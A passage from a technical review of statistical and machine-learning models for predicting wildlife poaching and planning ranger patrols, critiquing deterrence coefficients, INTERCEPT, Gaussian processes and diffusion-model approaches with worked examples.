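The number *z* is the cell's attractiveness to poachers, γ measures how much more rangers find when they search more, and β measures deterrence. The model has to include current effort because rangers who search less also find less. For that reason, an earlier test could not show whether poachers had stayed away from cells where patrols dropped from heavy to light, even though rangers found fewer signs of poaching there than in cells where patrols increased.

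For the 2021 paper, Xu and colleagues rebuilt the patrol routes from 138,000 GPS points recorded over seven years in Queen Elizabeth. With one-month periods, γ was 1.074 and β was −0.165. They had normalised effort, so each coefficient refers to a one-standard-deviation increase. One standard deviation more effort last month multiplies the odds of a find this month by e^−0.165 = 0.85, a cut of about 15%. In a cell with a 4.7% chance of a find, that would lower the chance to about 4%.

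The effect was negative and statistically significant at every interval tested, with coefficients between −0.042 and −0.306, but it was small. With three-month periods, β was −0.077, and the 2020 paper gives the standard deviation of past effort for that interval as 1.373, presumably in kilometres. Halving the odds of a find would then take an increase of nine standard deviations, or about 12 extra kilometres in the cell each quarter, while the average patrolled cell in Queen Elizabeth gets about 2 km.

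To look for displacement, Xu and colleagues added the past effort in the surrounding cells:

P(find in cell i) = logistic(zᵢ + γ × current effort + β × past effort + η × sum of neighbours' past effort)

For the eight cells surrounding a cell, η was 0.696, so one more unit of patrol effort in those cells doubles the odds of a find in the central cell. The paper concluded that patrols push poachers into nearby cells.

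### What the coefficients imply for total poaching

The 15% cut and the doubling come from different fits, so they are not directly comparable. In the fit with neighbours, β was −0.098, so extra effort in a cell cuts the odds there by only 9%.

The size of a "unit" of neighbouring effort also matters, and Xu and colleagues do not say whether they normalised each cell's effort before adding up the neighbours or normalised the sum. Suppose rangers raise their effort by one standard deviation in the centre cell of a nine-cell block where every cell starts with the same small risk. If each cell's effort was normalised first, the odds double in all eight neighbours and total poaching in the block rises by 88%. If the sum was normalised, the extra effort is only a fraction of a unit, and total poaching rises by 24% if effort in the eight neighbours varies independently, or by 7% if it rises and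 falls together.

All three figures are increases. The reduction is 9% of the poaching in one cell, so a rise of just over 1% in each of the eight neighbours cancels it. On these coefficients, patrolling a cell more heavily increases total poaching in the area.

The same calculation for the whole park implies that if rangers raised their effort everywhere by one standard deviation, the odds of a find would rise in every cell, by a factor of 1.8 to more than 200 depending on the interpretation. Displacement cannot increase poaching everywhere at once, because poachers who move into one cell have to come from another. The neighbour coefficient must therefore also reflect something other than displacement.

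An obvious possible explanation is that rangers patrol where they expect poaching. The attractiveness *z* accounts for lasting differences between cells, which is a real strength of the model, but not for changes over time. If poachers move into a stretch of the park boundary in May, rangers hear of it and patrol there, and in June there are still snares in all the cells along that stretch. Past effort in neighbouring cells would then predict finds even though the patrols had displaced nobody.

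This kind of selection also biases β, and the bias could go in either direction. If rangers follow poachers who stay put, heavy patrols go with more snares the next month, which hides some of the deterrence. If rangers rush to a cell after an unusually bad month, poaching may fall back to its normal level anyway, and the drop will look like deterrence. Removing snares also looks like deterrence, because a snare that rangers remove in May cannot be found in June, even if the poachers' habits have not changed.

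### Problems in the published tables

There is also reason to doubt the numbers, because the 2020 paper gives separate results for Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth, yet every row for Murchison Falls nearly matches a row for Queen Elizabeth. In the table, "1 year, 3 months" means the model uses a year of past effort to forecast the following three months.

| Park | Past and current period | Average *z* | γ | β |
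|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls | 3 months, 3 months | −9.284 | 1.076 | −0.162 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 1 month, 1 month | −9.285 | 1.074 | −0.165 |
| Murchison Falls | 1 year, 3 months | −9.287 | 1.062 | −0.216 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 1 year, 1 month | −9.287 | 1.061 | −0.217 |
| Murchison Falls | 1 year, 1 year | −8.563 | 2.159 | −0.306 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 1 year, 1 year | −8.559 | 2.159 | −0.306 |

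Results from two parks with different terrain, poachers and patrols would be unlikely to agree to the second or third decimal place, especially over periods of different lengths. Differences this small look more like the result of fitting the same data repeatedly. It is safest to assume that the evidence comes from one park, though it is not certain which. The 2021 paper describes its data as coming from Queen Elizabeth, but in its acknowledgements it thanks the Uganda Wildlife Authority for data from Murchison Falls.

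The 2020 paper also defines the neighbour term differently, using past finds of poaching in the surrounding cells where the 2021 paper uses past patrol effort. The coefficients on finds were 0.399, 0.383 and 0.562 for blocks of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 cells. These positive values are weak evidence of displacement, because poachers often set many snares in one area, so rangers who find some in one cell this season will probably find more in neighbouring cells next season.

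The results in the 2021 paper may have the same weakness. Its neighbour fit has an average *z* of −10.633, a γ of 0.687 and a β of −0.098. These are closer to the 2020 fit that used past finds over three months (−10.632, 0.688 and −0.097) than to the one that used past effort (−10.624, 0.685 and −0.077), although the 2021 table's caption gives the interval as one month. The published figures may have come from past finds rather than past effort. In that case the doubling would describe clusters of snares and would not show how poachers respond to patrols.

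Deterrence may still exist, since the idea is plausible and β had the same sign in every fit. But a planner should treat −0.165 as a rough guess and should not use 0.696 to decide where to send patrols.

### Later field studies of deterrence

In *Evidence of deterrence from patrol data* (2022), Dancer, Keane and colleagues looked for deterrence in records of 7,082 patrols from four parks in Africa and Southeast Asia. They divided the records into periods of two, four or six weeks and measured how much of the park the patrols covered in each period. They checked whether a rise in coverage preceded a fall in finds per unit of patrol effort. It did for snares in one park and for sightings of people in two.

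Three of the 24 tests gave significant results, and chance alone would produce about one, though all three pointed towards deterrence. Two of them disappeared when Dancer and colleagues counted every snare or person instead of the number of cells where rangers found any. The method measures change across a whole park, so it would miss poachers moving between cells. A fall in the snares or people found could also mean that poachers had left the park or swapped their snares for guns.

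Dancer and colleagues list earlier studies that reported deterrence in Sumatra, Rwanda and Uganda, and others that found none in South Africa and Tanzania. The evidence for Uganda is the 2020 analysis by Xu and colleagues.

The longest record comes from two neighbouring reserves in Vietnam, where rangers removed 118,151 snares between 2011 and 2021. *Addressing the Southeast Asian snaring crisis* (Tilker, Niedballa and colleagues, 2024) uses an occupancy model to allow for snares that patrols missed, and estimates that the share of the area with snares fell from 50% to 31%. Most of the decline came before 2016, and the share then stayed roughly level. Cells that rangers had patrolled more in the previous three years were less likely to have snares, with coefficients of −0.48 in 2016 and −0.67 in 2021.

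This is better evidence that sustained patrolling reduces snaring than the Ugandan coefficients are. It does not separate the effect of deterring poachers from that of removing snares, because rangers had spent those three years taking snares out of the same cells. Poachers might carry on regardless because setting a snare costs about $1.13, while removing one costs about $20.50.

People who work in conservation tend to believe that patrols deter poachers. In interviews for *Evaluating synthetic substitutes to reduce illegal harvesting and support species recovery*, 16 of 22 park staff, conservation workers and other stakeholders called patrols a key reason for the recovery of leopards, partly because poachers had come to expect arrest. Their answers are informed opinions, not measurements of what poachers did.

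Patrols probably deter some poaching in some places, but nobody has measured the effect well. There is even less evidence on how much poaching moves elsewhere. A park could learn more by raising patrols in some randomly chosen areas for a few months, keeping them steady in others, and then searching all of these areas and the cells around them equally hard.

### Strengths and limits of a weighted sum

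A linear model can have very few parameters, which suits parks with only a few dozen or a few hundred finds. SUQR has three weights, and CAPTURE has 18 for each combination of season and type of poaching. Any set of records also has a single best set of SUQR weights, so two teams with the same data will get the same answer. In the game with 24 targets, Nguyen and colleagues re-estimated the weights from only 388 choices. Plans based on the old weights clearly beat a rival planning method in 8 of 22 games, and plans based on the new weights did so in 11.

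The weights are also easy to check. If a fitted model suggests that poachers prefer places near roads and water, a ranger can judge whether that is true of the park. A weight with the wrong sign often points to a fault in the records.

The deterrence model lacks some of these advantages. It has a separate attractiveness value for each cell, so a park of 2,500 cells needs more than 2,500 parameters. Xu and colleagues chose this because they thought a weighted sum of terrain features would estimate attractiveness badly. With separate values, the model cannot make forecasts for a cell with no patrol records. If rangers have searched a cell and never found anything, the fit keeps improving as the cell's attractiveness *z* falls, so the estimate depends on when the fitting stops.

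A weighted sum also leaves out interactions unless the modeller adds them. Suppose that in the dry season, when animals gather at water, poachers strike 20% of cells near rivers and 5% of the others, and that these rates are reversed in the wet season. If there are equal numbers of each kind of cell, a logistic regression on distance to river and season forecasts 12.5% everywhere. Adding a term for "near a river in the dry season" fixes this, but the modeller has to think of it. CAPTURE fits separate weights for each of four seasons, which leaves much less data for each fit.

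Thresholds cause a similar difficulty. Poachers may ignore patrols in a cell until rangers appear there every week, and then abandon the cell. A single coefficient on patrol effort gives the first kilometre patrolled the same deterrent effect as the tenth. A planner might then spread patrols over many cells, too thinly to deter anyone.

Apart from the neighbour term, CAPTURE and the deterrence model treat cells as independent. For example, ten cells along a valley might each have a 10% chance of snares in a given month. If the cells are independent, rangers who search the whole valley and miss nothing will find snares in about two months out of three. If a single gang works the valley, all ten cells may have snares in one month out of ten and none in the other nine. The forecast for each cell is 10% in both cases, so a manager who has only those ten numbers cannot distinguish between them.

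## Fitting decision trees and Gaussian processes

A decision tree can pick up thresholds and interactions that a weighted sum misses unless the modeller adds them. To build one, a program tries many yes-or-no questions on the rows and keeps the one that best separates rows with finds from rows without. Suppose rangers found poaching in 10 of 100 rows, and 9 of those 10 are among the 30 rows less than 2 km from the park boundary. Asking whether a cell is less than 2 km from the boundary splits the rows into a group of 30 with finds in 30% and a group of 70 with finds in 1.4%. The program then looks for the best question within each group and repeats this until the groups are small. The forecast for a new cell is the share of rows with finds in the group it falls into.

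In the earlier example where poachers move to the rivers in the dry season, a decision tree can recover the rates that the logistic regression averaged together, but only if it splits on both season and distance to a river. Splitting on either one alone leaves the same average rate on both sides, so a program that stops as soon as a split brings no gain will also miss the pattern.

Single trees are also unstable, because a few extra finds can change the first question and everything below it. Researchers therefore combine many trees. Bagging trains each tree on a random resample of the rows and averages the forecasts. Boosting trains the trees one after another, each on the errors of the earlier ones.

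### INTERCEPT against CAPTURE

Kar, Ford and colleagues (2017), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, turned to trees after failing to repair CAPTURE, a two-layer model that treats attacks as hidden. CAPTURE had predicted well where rangers would find signs of poaching, but Kar's team wanted to predict where poachers would strike. That depends on the attack layer alone, which sometimes predicted a nearly certain attack in 80% of cells. Because the records contain only what rangers found, the fitted model can greatly overestimate attacks and still forecast finds decently by underestimating the chance of detection. CAPTURE also took about six hours to run. The team tried a simpler detection layer, past patrols in place of current ones, and a penalty for inaccessible cells, but every variant scored worse than the original.

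Their replacement, INTERCEPT, flags a cell if at least three of its five decision trees flag it. One is an ordinary tree. Two others count a false alarm as 0.6 and 0.9 of an error, respectively, because some apparent false alarms are attacks that rangers missed. The last two use BoostIT, which trains a tree, marks every cell with enough flagged neighbours (at least two for one tree, three for the other), and retrains the tree with that mark as an extra feature. This lets the forecast form clusters, which an ordinary tree isn't designed to do.

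Kar and colleagues used records from Queen Elizabeth from 2003 to 2015. They merged all the training years into one label per cell, which was 1 if rangers had ever found anything there. Besides precision and recall, they used the L&L score, which is the square of recall divided by the share of cells flagged, so flagging every cell scores 1. The score suits patrol records because calculating it doesn't require assuming that nobody was in the cells with empty labels.

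| Test year | Model | Precision | Recall | Cells flagged | L&L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | CAPTURE | 0.25 | 0.39 | 4.3% | 3.52 |
| 2014 | INTERCEPT | 0.37 | 0.45 | 3.5% | 5.83 |
| 2015 | CAPTURE | 0.13 | 0.63 | 37% | 1.08 |
| 2015 | INTERCEPT | 0.63 | 0.41 | 4.9% | 3.46 |

The shares of cells flagged can be calculated from recall and L&L. In 2015, after a change in how rangers collected data, CAPTURE flagged more than a third of the park and did barely better than flagging all of it. INTERCEPT also forecast the rangers' finds better, with an AUPR of 0.45 against 0.33 in 2014 and 0.49 against 0.29 in 2015.

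Much of the gain came from combining the trees. A single ordinary tree had an L&L of 1.8 in 2014 and 2.01 in 2015, and the best single BoostIT tree reached 2.23 and 2.45. The voting rule also matters. In 2015, flagging a cell when any one of five trees did raised recall to 0.68 but cut precision to 0.23, while requiring all five to agree gave a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.16. The first rule might suit the few parks that have plenty of rangers.

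These numbers probably overstate INTERCEPT's performance somewhat. Kar and colleagues compared 41 models in 193 variants on the same two test years, so the best result is likely to be partly luck. They also removed test cells whose features matched a training cell but whose label differed, about 10% of the test data. This raises every model's score, and it can't be done when predicting a future year because the labels aren't yet known.

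The comparison is weak evidence about linear models in general. Logistic regression predicted no attacks, so its precision and L&L are undefined. This is probably because its cut-off was 50%, which few cells can reach when only 3% to 7% are positive. CAPTURE's cut-off was its own average prediction. Logistic regression might have ranked the cells quite well, but we can't tell from these scores.

Trees are much faster, which matters where a ranger post has only an old laptop. Gholami timed several models on a machine with 8 GB of memory. A hybrid of bagged trees and a Markov random field, which models hidden attacks and links between neighbouring cells, took more than four hours on the Murchison Falls data. iWare-E with bagged trees took about three minutes. The hybrid's AUCs for the three test years were 0.66, 0.69 and 0.69, and iWare-E's were 0.69, 0.69 and 0.68.

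### Illegal fishing and logging

Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park bans fishing in about a third of its area. Thiault, Weekers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting poaching risk in marine protected areas for improved patrol efficiency*, used boosted trees to map the risk of illegal recreational fishing in the 44 no-take zones around Cairns. They had 221 reported incidents from January 2015 to March 2019, but no reliable records of places where nobody fished illegally. So they placed 498 artificial absences across the zones and weighted all the points by patrol effort, giving more weight to incidents in rarely patrolled water and to absences in heavily patrolled water.

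The number of motorboats registered within 50 km mattered most for risk, followed by depth, distance to the nearest boat ramp and the slope of the sea bottom. Risk stayed low until there were about 100 boats within 50 km and then climbed. It dropped beyond about 45 km from a ramp. The strongest interaction was between the number of boats and the distance to a ramp. Four of the 44 zones accounted for 75% of patrol activity, while some southern zones with similar risk had far fewer patrols.

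The model's AUC was 0.93, well above any result from Uganda, but its task was easier. It had to tell real incidents from artificial points, some of them presumably in deep water far from any boat ramp. The model was also cross-validated within the same four years, so its AUC does not measure how well it would forecast the next year. *Illegal fishing and compliance management in marine protected areas* (Weekers, Petrossian and Thiault, 2021) extended the work to the whole marine park with 947 incidents, added the weather, and reached an AUC of 0.98, again against artificial absences. Risk was highest with less than 10 knots of wind and less than a metre of swell. Anglers do stay home in rough seas, but patrol boats may also go out less. The weights correct only for where patrols went, so some of the weather effect may come from when they went out.

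*Fishery catch records support machine learning-based prediction of illegal fishing* (Watson, Ames and colleagues, 2023) uses decision trees to detect illegal fishing on the US West Coast after it has happened. Some boats there carry no tracking device and are allowed to fish only within three nautical miles of shore. From the species and weights in a boat's catch, random forests (bagged trees that also sample the features) and boosted trees could tell with 97% accuracy whether it had fished further out. Applied to nearly 60,000 landings with no observer on board, they flagged more than 500 for investigators to check by hand. A 3% error rate would produce about 1,800 mistakes in 60,000 landings, so a flag is only a reason to look at a boat's papers. The method could help a coast guard decide whom to inspect, but it does not forecast where to patrol.

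For logging, the nearest equivalents forecast forest loss of any kind. The Dutch branch of WWF developed Forest Foresight, which maps, months ahead, where trees are likely to disappear. Forest Foresight's *Technical Deep Dive* reports that the boosted-tree program XGBoost beat support vector machines and neural networks in the project's own tests. According to WWF-NL's *Forest Foresight*, the system covers about 65,000 square kilometres in Gabon, where a government agency now runs it. Wageningen University & Research's *AI system predicts illegal deforestation* credits it with preventing the clearing of 30 hectares near a gold mine. In *XGBOOST and Multitemporal DETER Data for Deforestation Forecasting*, Cué La Rosa, Ferrari and colleagues, one of whom works at Brazil's federal environment agency, also apply XGBoost to that country's deforestation data.

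These forecasts, like satellite alerts, do not separate illegal felling from legal clearing and mostly miss loggers who take single trees. They are weaker evidence about illegal loggers than the snare records are about poachers.

### How a Gaussian process forecasts

Decision trees usually predict a single probability for each cell, without the variance that a Gaussian process provides. A Gaussian process gives each cell a hidden score, where 0 is the park's average and higher scores mean more poaching.

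The first ingredient is the kernel, a formula for how strongly the scores of two cells go together. A common choice is

k(a, b) = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where *d* is the distance between the cells, measured in their features (slope, distance to a road and so on) as well as or instead of kilometres. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. Two identical cells have a kernel value of 1, two cells one length scale apart have 0.61, and two cells three length scales apart have 0.01.

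The prior is what the model assumes before it has any data. Here each cell's score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the kernel value of two cells is the covariance of their scores. Rangers then patrol one cell and measure a score of 2, well above average. The measurement is imperfect, so the modeller adds a noise variance of 0.25. For a neighbouring cell with a kernel value of 0.6, the updated mean and variance (the posterior) are

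mean = 0.6 / (1 + 0.25) × 2 = 0.96

variance = 1 − 0.6² / (1 + 0.25) = 0.712

The same two formulas give the values for any other cell:

| Cell | Kernel value with the patrolled cell | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrolled cell | 1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Neighbour | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.712 |
| Distant cell | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model allows for noise in the measurement of 2, so it sets the patrolled cell's mean to 1.6. The measurement has a smaller effect on the neighbouring cell and does not change the distant cell's mean or variance.

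With many measurements, the arithmetic is the same but uses matrices:

mean = **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**y**

variance = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**k**

Here **y** lists the measurements, K holds the kernel values between all pairs of patrolled cells, **k** holds those between the new cell and each patrolled cell, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix.

The measurements **y** appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. If the rangers had measured −2, the neighbour's mean would be −0.96 and its variance would still be 0.712. So with a fixed kernel and noise, the variance depends only on where rangers have been. In practice, modellers fit the length scale and the noise to the data, so what rangers find does affect the variance, but only through these settings, which apply to the whole park.

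This makes it easy to calculate beforehand how much a patrol would reduce the model's uncertainty. A second patrol in the same cell would cut the neighbour's variance only from 0.712 to 0.68, because it mainly averages out the noise. A patrol in a cell on the neighbour's opposite side, and just as similar to it, would cut the variance to 0.48.

Gaussian processes are slow to fit because the time needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of rows, so twice the data takes about eight times as long. Gholami reports that Gaussian processes within iWare-E took up to seven hours, even though she trained them on small subsets of the data, whereas decision trees ran almost instantly.

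### Yes-or-no labels

Patrol records mostly contain labels of 0 and 1 instead of measured scores. The usual solution is to pass the hidden score through the logistic function, as logistic regression does with its weighted sum.

The exact formulas no longer apply, because a 0 or a 1 is not a score plus normal noise, so programs approximate. A common method finds the hidden scores that best fit both the labels and the prior, then places a normal distribution around them, which is wider where the labels and prior constrain the scores less. To get a cell's probability, the program averages the logistic function over that distribution. If a cell's mean score is low, greater uncertainty alone can raise its probability and move it up the ranking, because the logistic curve rises more above a low score than it falls below it. For example, a cell with a mean score of −3 gets 4.7% with almost no variance,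 but about 13% with a variance of 4.

A label also gives much less information than a measurement. With this approximation, a single yes-or-no label in the patrolled cell would lower the neighbour's variance only from 1 to 0.93. Each label gives even less information about the hidden score where finds are very unlikely, so a park with few finds may need many patrols before the variance drops much. The variance now also depends slightly on the labels, because they affect the estimated probability of a find.

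### The comparison of 2020

Xu and colleagues tested bagged versions of three base models on the records from Uganda and Cambodia: decision trees, Gaussian processes and support vector machines. A support vector machine fits the boundary that separates positive from negative rows with the widest margin. They ran each model on its own and inside iWare-E, the ensemble that drops negative rows with little patrol effort. The figures are AUCs averaged over three test years.

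| Park | SVM alone | Trees alone | GP alone | SVM, iWare-E | Trees, iWare-E | GP, iWare-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls | 0.512 | 0.599 | 0.633 | 0.683 | 0.699 | 0.697 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 0.503 | 0.626 | 0.635 | 0.632 | 0.720 | 0.721 |
| Srepok | 0.668 | 0.648 | 0.619 | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.784 |
| Srepok, dry season | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.626 | 0.527 | 0.622 | 0.757 |

In Uganda, decision trees and Gaussian processes perform about equally well inside iWare-E. Handling missed detections raised the trees' AUC by about 0.1 in both parks, while switching from trees to a Gaussian process changed AUC by at most 0.002. A park manager there could use either, but trees would take less time.

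In Srepok the Gaussian process has a clearly higher AUC than the trees on average, but the results vary a lot from year to year. It scored below the trees in 2016 (0.825 against 0.865) and well above them in 2017 (0.847 against 0.742) and 2018 (0.680 against 0.541). These test years contain very few finds. Gholami lists 8,491 rows for 2017, of which 0.1%, or roughly eight, are positive. With so few, moving one positive from the top of the ranking to the middle lowers the AUC by 0.06, about the size of the average lead.

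Her thesis also contains an earlier run of the same comparison, with a different rule for combining the classifiers in iWare-E, in which the Gaussian processes had no lead. Their three-year average for Srepok was about 0.74, compared with 0.75 for the trees. The dry-season result is firmer because the Gaussian process beat the trees by about 0.1 or more in each of the three years, but it is based on only 76 positive rows in six years of records. Gaussian processes plausibly cope better with very rare finds, but one park is weak evidence for this.

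*Enhancing Poaching Predictions for Under-Resourced Wildlife Conservation Parks Using Remote Sensing Imagery* (2020) again uses decision trees inside iWare-E, with features such as elevation and rainfall drawn from satellite data for parks that lack their own maps.

### Variance from trees and from Gaussian processes

Because accuracy was so close, Xu and colleagues preferred Gaussian processes mainly for their variance, which they wanted in order to plan patrols that avoid uncertain forecasts. Bagged trees can also supply a variance, based on how much the individual trees' forecasts differ. For one classifier on the Murchison Falls data, with 2016 as the test year, the correlation across cells between variance and forecast was 0.979 for the trees and −0.198 for the Gaussian process.

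A correlation of 0.979 means that the variance between the trees' forecasts rises almost linearly with the forecast risk. Ranking cells by variance would therefore give a planner nearly the same list as ranking them by risk, and avoiding uncertain cells would mean avoiding the riskiest ones. A strong correlation is expected when risks are low. If the chance of a find is *p*, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), which rises almost in step with *p* while *p* is small. For forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 30%, the correlation between *p* and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.99. The variance between trees is a different quantity, but it tends to grow in the same way, since trees that nearly all forecast zero cannot differ much.

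Trees also don't account for distance from the data. If no ranger has ever patrolled more than 10 km from a road, a tree puts a cell 30 km from a road in the same group as one at 10 km. All the trees may make similar predictions for the farther cell, giving a low variance even though there is no patrol data there. A Gaussian process returns to its prior variance in such areas.

But a low correlation with the forecast does not make a variance accurate. Random numbers would also have a correlation near zero, and they would be useless. A planner needs calibrated variances, meaning that forecasts with a high variance miss by more, and by about as much as the variance implies. The comparison of correlations does not test this, and it covers a single classifier in one park and one year. The high variance in the rarely patrolled southeast of Murchison Falls does not show calibration either, because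 the formula gives high variance wherever data are scarce.

Xu and colleagues also argue that the variance is intrinsic to a Gaussian process, whereas for trees it is only a stand-in. That is true, but a Gaussian process calculates its variance from assumptions that can be wrong. Suppose the real length scale in the worked example is half of what the modeller assumed. The true kernel value between the two cells is then 0.13 instead of 0.6. The model still gives the neighbour a variance of 0.712, but its forecast has an average squared error of 1.16. Ignoring the patrol and forecasting 0 would give an error of only 1, so the patrol makes the model more confident but less accurate.

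A simple way to check calibration on held-out records is to take cells with similar forecasts, split them into high-variance and low-variance groups, and see whether the observed share of finds differs more from the forecast in the high-variance group. Srepok has too few finds for this, but Murchison Falls probably has enough. However, rangers seldom visit high-variance cells, so somebody would have to patrol a random sample of them.

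## Deciding whether a simple model can express enough

A model that treats cells as independent cannot describe a valley that one gang either fills with snares or leaves alone. Kong and colleagues cite such links between cells as a reason to replace linear models and decision trees with generative models. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* extends the criticism to Gaussian processes, which it describes as offering only "parameterized predictive distributions with limited expressiveness".

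The case for richer models depends on four claims: poachers behave in several distinct ways; linear models and Gaussian processes, at least as researchers have used them in parks, cannot represent that; planners need to know the whole range of possible outcomes, not just the average; and parks have enough records to train a model that can represent that range. If any of these is false, a richer model may still estimate averages better, but its ability to represent complicated distributions will not improve a patrol.

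### Ten snares in one of two areas

Suppose a herd grazes in areas A and B. Each month a gang sets ten snares in either A or B, with equal probability. Rangers have one unit of patrol effort. An effort of *x* in an area removes a fraction 1 − e⁻ˣ of the snares there, and the park loses the herd if more than four snares remain in either area.

The average forecast is five snares in each area. Splitting one unit of effort equally would leave 5 × e^−0.5 = 3.03 snares in each, so the herd looks safe. Putting the whole unit into A would leave 1.84 snares there and 5 in B, so the herd looks doomed. A planner who relies on the average will therefore split the effort.

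In reality the ten snares are all in one area. If the team splits its effort evenly, half a unit goes to that area and leaves 6.07 snares, so the park loses the herd every time. A full unit there leaves 3.68, so a team that picks one area at random for all its effort saves the herd half the time, which is the best any plan with this budget can do. The average was correct for both areas, but the number of snares in an area never equals it in any month.

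### Goals that need only an average

The best plan changes if the harm is simply proportional to the number of snares left. The expected number left is then

5e⁻ˣ + 5e⁻⁽¹⁻ˣ⁾

where *x* is the effort in A. This comes to 6.07 for an even split and 6.84 if all the effort goes to one area, so the even split is now best and the planner with the average forecast finds it. With many cells, the expected harm is the sum of *m*ᵢ × e^(−xᵢ), where *m*ᵢ is the average number of snares in cell *i* under the planned patrols. Two forecasts with the same averages lead to the same plan, however much they differ otherwise.

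A generative model could still estimate the averages better here. But decision trees or a linear model with an added term can do that too, so that is not a reason to model the whole distribution.

Many of park managers' goals require only an average for each cell, such as removing as many snares as possible or choosing the forty cells most likely to have activity. Xu and colleagues' planner gives one point for each attack that rangers detect and adds the points across cells, so it needs one probability per cell at each level of effort, plus the variance that they use to avoid uncertain forecasts.

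Other goals depend on the shape of the forecast within a cell. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* measures success by the number of animals left, which in each cell is

max(N₀eʳ − αe^(ψz − θx), 0)

where N₀ is the initial population, *r* its growth rate, *z* the number of snares and *x* the patrol effort. The other letters are constants that set how much damage snares do and how much patrols prevent. The river cell and the road cell described earlier both average one snare a month, but the road cell's snares come ten at a time, in one month out of ten. With ψ = 0.5, the average of e^(ψz) is 1.65 for the river cell and 15.7 for the road cell, so expected losses at equal effort are more than nine times as high by the road. A forecast of the average alone would hide this completely.

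Even so, as long as no cell's population falls to zero, the planner can calculate the expected result from the average of e^(ψz), without the whole distribution of snares. A modeller could train a linear model or a decision tree to predict that one number. The formula is also a strong assumption, because at ψ = 0.5 each extra snare does 65% more damage than the one before it. In most places, the tenth snare probably kills about as many animals as the first, or fewer.

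### One cell at a time or all cells together

The total in that formula is a sum over cells, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Dependence between cells therefore doesn't change the expected total, and a joint distribution would give the same plan as separate forecasts for each cell. Dependence does matter if the planner guards against a worst case, because a bad month is the combined result of what happens across the whole park.

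Links between cells also matter for some ordinary goals. Suppose one gang always works cells 1 and 2 together, in half of all months, and an unconnected poacher uses cell 3 in 40% of months. A team can search two cells a month and finds any activity there. If the manager wants to find as many active cells as possible, cells 1 and 2 are the best choice, with an average of 1.0 a month against 0.9 for cells 1 and 3. If the manager wants at least one find a month, perhaps to give investigators a lead, cells 1 and 3 are better, because they succeed in 70% of months and cells 1 and 2 in only 50%. A planner who assumed the cells were independent would expect cells 1 and 2 to succeed in 75% of months, and would choose them instead.

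Managers who most want to avoid a disastrous month also need a joint forecast. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) replaces the average with measures that give more weight to bad outcomes and applies them to a patrol game with ten targets.

To help judge how good the joint forecast has to be, the table shows the herd's chance of survival if each of six forecasts were true.

| Forecast | Effort split evenly | All effort in one area |
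|---|---|---|
| Exactly five snares in each area | 100% | 0% |
| Ten separate choices between A and B | 66% | 38% |
| Normal distributions, areas independent | 39% | 37% |
| Normal distributions, areas linked | 25% | 30% |
| Ten or none in each area, areas independent | 25% | 50% |
| Ten in one area and none in the other (the truth) | 0% | 50% |

SUQR scores each cell by its coverage, reward and penalty. If the planner treats each snare as a separate choice, SUQR produces the second forecast. Ten coin tosses seldom all land the same way, so this forecast almost rules out all ten snares being in one cell, which happens every month. The normal distributions have the correct average and standard deviation, both 5. In the linked version, the two counts always add up to ten.

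Only the last three forecasts lead to the right plan, and two of them are wrong about the poachers. Under the linked normal distribution, the most likely outcome is five snares in each area, but the best plan is still to put all the effort in one place. The same plan is best under the forecast that is correct for each area separately but leaves out the link between them. A planner can therefore sometimes choose well without an accurate joint distribution. But under the linked normal forecast the right plan comes out only slightly ahead, and the forecast underestimates its chance of success, which would mislead a manager deciding whether to pay for a second team.

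### Ignorance and variability

A forecast can be uncertain because rangers know little about a cell or because poaching there varies unpredictably from month to month. Suppose rangers have searched cell X thoroughly for 60 months and found snares in 30 of them, with no pattern. Nobody has ever searched cell Y. Poachers use Y either every month or never, and both are equally likely. The right forecast for next month is 50% in both cells.

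The two cells call for different patrols over a year. In X, a team that patrols every month makes 12 patrols and finds snares on six of them. In Y, the team can go once and return each month only if it finds snares. On average this also gives six successful patrols but takes only 6.5 patrols. Reducing ignorance is worthwhile in Y because one patrol can settle whether poachers set snares there, whereas another patrol in X teaches the rangers almost nothing.

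The variance that Xu and colleagues take from their Gaussian process measures uncertainty caused by limited data. It would be high in Y and low in X, although the poachers in X are hard to predict. In the two-area example, after 100 well-searched months the rangers would know the average for each area to within about half a snare, and the variance of the hidden score would be close to zero. Next month's count would still be either 0 or 10. A model of counts puts that variation in the noise term, which a standard Gaussian process assumes is the same everywhere.

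The spread of samples from a diffusion model mostly measures how much snare placement varies. If poachers set ten snares in A half the time and ten in B the other half, a well-trained model's samples would split the same way. The usual training doesn't make the samples spread out where there are no records, so they might all show much the same clear pattern for an area that no ranger has visited. A modeller can get some warning of this by training several models on different samples of the records and checking where they disagree.

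A planner who replaces a Gaussian process with a diffusion model gets a more detailed picture of how poachers vary, but may no longer know where predictions are unreliable for lack of data. A park with six months of records probably needs to know where its data is lacking more than it needs the added detail.

### Two meanings of "non-parametric"

The word "non-parametric" is confusing here because people use it for both kinds of model. Statisticians call a Gaussian process non-parametric because it does not fix the form of the relation between features and risk. With enough data, it can learn that risk peaks 3 km from a road, or that rivers matter only in the dry season, without anyone adding a term for either pattern.

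Its forecast for one cell still has a fixed shape. For counts, the standard version gives a normal distribution, which is symmetrical and has one peak. In the two-area example, that distribution has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. It therefore peaks at five snares, a count that never occurs, and puts 16% of the probability on counts below zero.

*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* uses "non-parametric" to describe distributions with no fixed shape. A diffusion model has many parameters, but they do not restrict its forecast to a bell curve, so the forecast can have one peak at 0 and another at 10.

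The fixed shape does no harm when the label is yes or no, because a single probability is then the whole forecast for a cell. Xu and colleagues used such labels, so the criticism does not apply to their single-cell forecasts. It still applies to forecasts of snare counts and to joint forecasts of several cells.

### Stretching the simple models

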